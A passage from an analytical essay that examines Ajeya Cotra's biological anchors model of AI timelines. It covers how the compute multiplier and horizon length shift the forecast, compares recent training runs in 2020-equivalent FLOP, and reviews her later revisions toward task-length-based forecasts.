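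| Hypothesis | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher multiplier on running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | None, because it has its own multiplier |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 63-fold |
| Genome anchor | 10% | Tenfold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 63-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 63-fold |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | Tenfold |
| More than any anchor predicts | 10% | None |

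These weights are from Cotra's report. Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. The genome anchor changes only tenfold because its parameter count is fixed. The evolution anchor also changes tenfold, because Cotra used the same uncertainty about machine designs to adjust evolution's computation.

The weighted average change is about 1.4 OOM. The median moves slightly more, since it depends mostly on the hypotheses with a lot of probability near it. Adding up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, gives 35% before the medium-horizon anchor is included and 65% after, so the overall median falls close to that anchor's own. With bell curves of plausible widths in place of Cotra's exact distributions, the overall median moves by about 1.6 OOM. That is four to seven years at her 2020 rates, depending on whether spending is still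 growing. Epoch AI gives the median date as 2052, so a tenfold higher multiplier would push it to the late 2050s.

A tenfold change in the lifetime anchor's multiplier hardly moves the median, because at most 5% of the probability could cross it.

Cotra's market correction, which discounts totals below 1e27 FLOP, would cancel some of the effect of a lower multiplier. As the multiplier falls, more of the short-horizon anchor's distribution ends up in that range. Cotra would then trust that anchor less and shift weight towards anchors that require more compute.

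### The multiplier and the horizon

Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Making the horizon ten times longer requires ten times as much training compute, whereas making the multiplier ten times larger requires 63 times as much. But the horizon could be anywhere from one subjective second to 32 subjective years, a range of nine orders of magnitude. The median horizon of the long anchor is 1 million times that of the short anchor, which moves the forecast by about 15 years at the 2020 rates with growing spending. To have the same effect, the multiplier would have to rise from 10 to about 20,000, twice the top of Cotra's range.

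Her extreme values for the multiplier give training compute estimates 10.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) apart, compared with 9 OOM for the horizon. However, she considered multipliers near 10 much more likely than the extremes, whereas she treated every order of magnitude within each of the three horizon anchors as equally likely. The two uncertainties are therefore similar in size, and resolving only one would still leave a very wide forecast.

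*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice of horizon turned out to matter little, because the high and low anchors cancel out and keeping only the medium one barely changes the result. This is true of the median with Cotra's weights. The paper also argues that the differences between horizons hardly matter over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. That is less convincing, since the short and long anchors are about six orders of magnitude apart.

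The same essay rules out the "seconds" anchor because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that they can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. If a model trained mostly to predict the next word can do long tasks, a short training horizon may be enough, so METR's results could make the "seconds" anchor more plausible.

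### Recent training runs in 2020 terms

To compare a recent training run with Cotra's requirements, one has to multiply its total by the improvement in algorithms since 2020.

| Training run | Actual FLOP | 2020-equivalent at Cotra's rate | 2020-equivalent at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2e25 | 4e25 | 4e26 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 2e27 | 1e29 |

These figures count from mid-2020, when Cotra finished her report. Grok 4's total is twice the lifetime anchor's original median of 1e27 at the slower rate and about 100 times that median at the faster rate. The faster-rate total also exceeds the corrected median of 1e28, but it is only about 1/80 of the short-horizon median.

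Grok 4 didn't speed up economic growth tenfold, which is evidence against the lifetime anchor but doesn't refute it, because Cotra's spread was so wide. Even a symmetrical curve with her median and standard deviation would put about a third of its probability above 1e29 FLOP. Also, a model capable of transforming the economy might not do so until companies have had time to put it to use.

The comparison also tests low values of the running multiplier. With a 32-second horizon, Cotra's formula requires about 6e28 FLOP at a multiplier of 0.1 and 3.5e30 at a multiplier of 1. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4 passed the first amount but not the second. In that case, someone who thinks the right multiplier for 2020 was 0.1 has to explain why no transformative model has appeared. Perhaps the horizon is longer or adoption is slow.

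The rate of algorithmic progress is the weakest part of this conversion. Over five years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of about 60. Nobody has trained a network using 2020 methods and 1e29 FLOP to see whether it matches Grok 4, and some improvements may help more with language than with the abilities models still need to become transformative.

It would also be a mistake to lower the 2020 multiplier because models in 2026 need few operations, and then credit the same models with six years of algorithmic progress. Some of that progress is why they need so few, so it would be counted twice. A forecaster can account for it in either the multiplier or the rate of algorithmic progress, but not both. A threefold improvement each year for six years reduces the training requirement about 730-fold, the same effect as cutting the multiplier from 10 to about 0.26.

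Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress produced this factor of 60 in five years, which is almost exactly the effect of setting the multiplier ten times too high. The underestimate's effect also grows every year, whereas an error in the multiplier stays the same size. Yet she allowed the multiplier to vary by six orders of magnitude and gave price declines and algorithmic progress only single values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this in a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and thought it made the model overconfident.

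Updating the growth rates can move the forecast date a long way even if the multiplier stays the same. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility of AI speeding up AI research to the biological anchors model, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030.

### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 model had given about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050.

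The most important reason was that Cotra had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly build better ones. This should take a smaller model, though she didn't say how much smaller. The lower bar strengthens the case for the 1 OOM she had subtracted for reduced ability, but doesn't affect the 2 OOM she had added for inferior designs. If it reduced the running compute needed by one more OOM, the forecast date would move 4.6 years earlier at the 2020 rates.

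She also gave more weight to short horizons, since a model that speeds up AI research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. She added a hypothesis in which training a brain-sized model takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model, with a horizon of about one subjective second instead of 32. The shorter horizon lowers the compute requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which moves the forecast almost four years earlier at the 2020 rates. She also decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, which moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier.

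By early 2026 Cotra was working at METR and basing her forecasts on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that she revised her month-old predictions because software engineering agents were improving faster than she had expected. The length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every 212 days between 2019 and 2025, but was now doubling about every three and a half months. According to the newsletter Import AI, she expected agents to handle 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026.

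An online summary of a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives her forecast for "AI Research Parity" as early 2030. The summary seems to define parity as the point at which a developer would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. That is an earlier milestone than tenfold economic growth, so the date can't be compared directly with her old median of 2050. Forecasts of this kind extrapolate from what AI systems have already done, so they don't require a multiplier or an estimate of the brain's computation.
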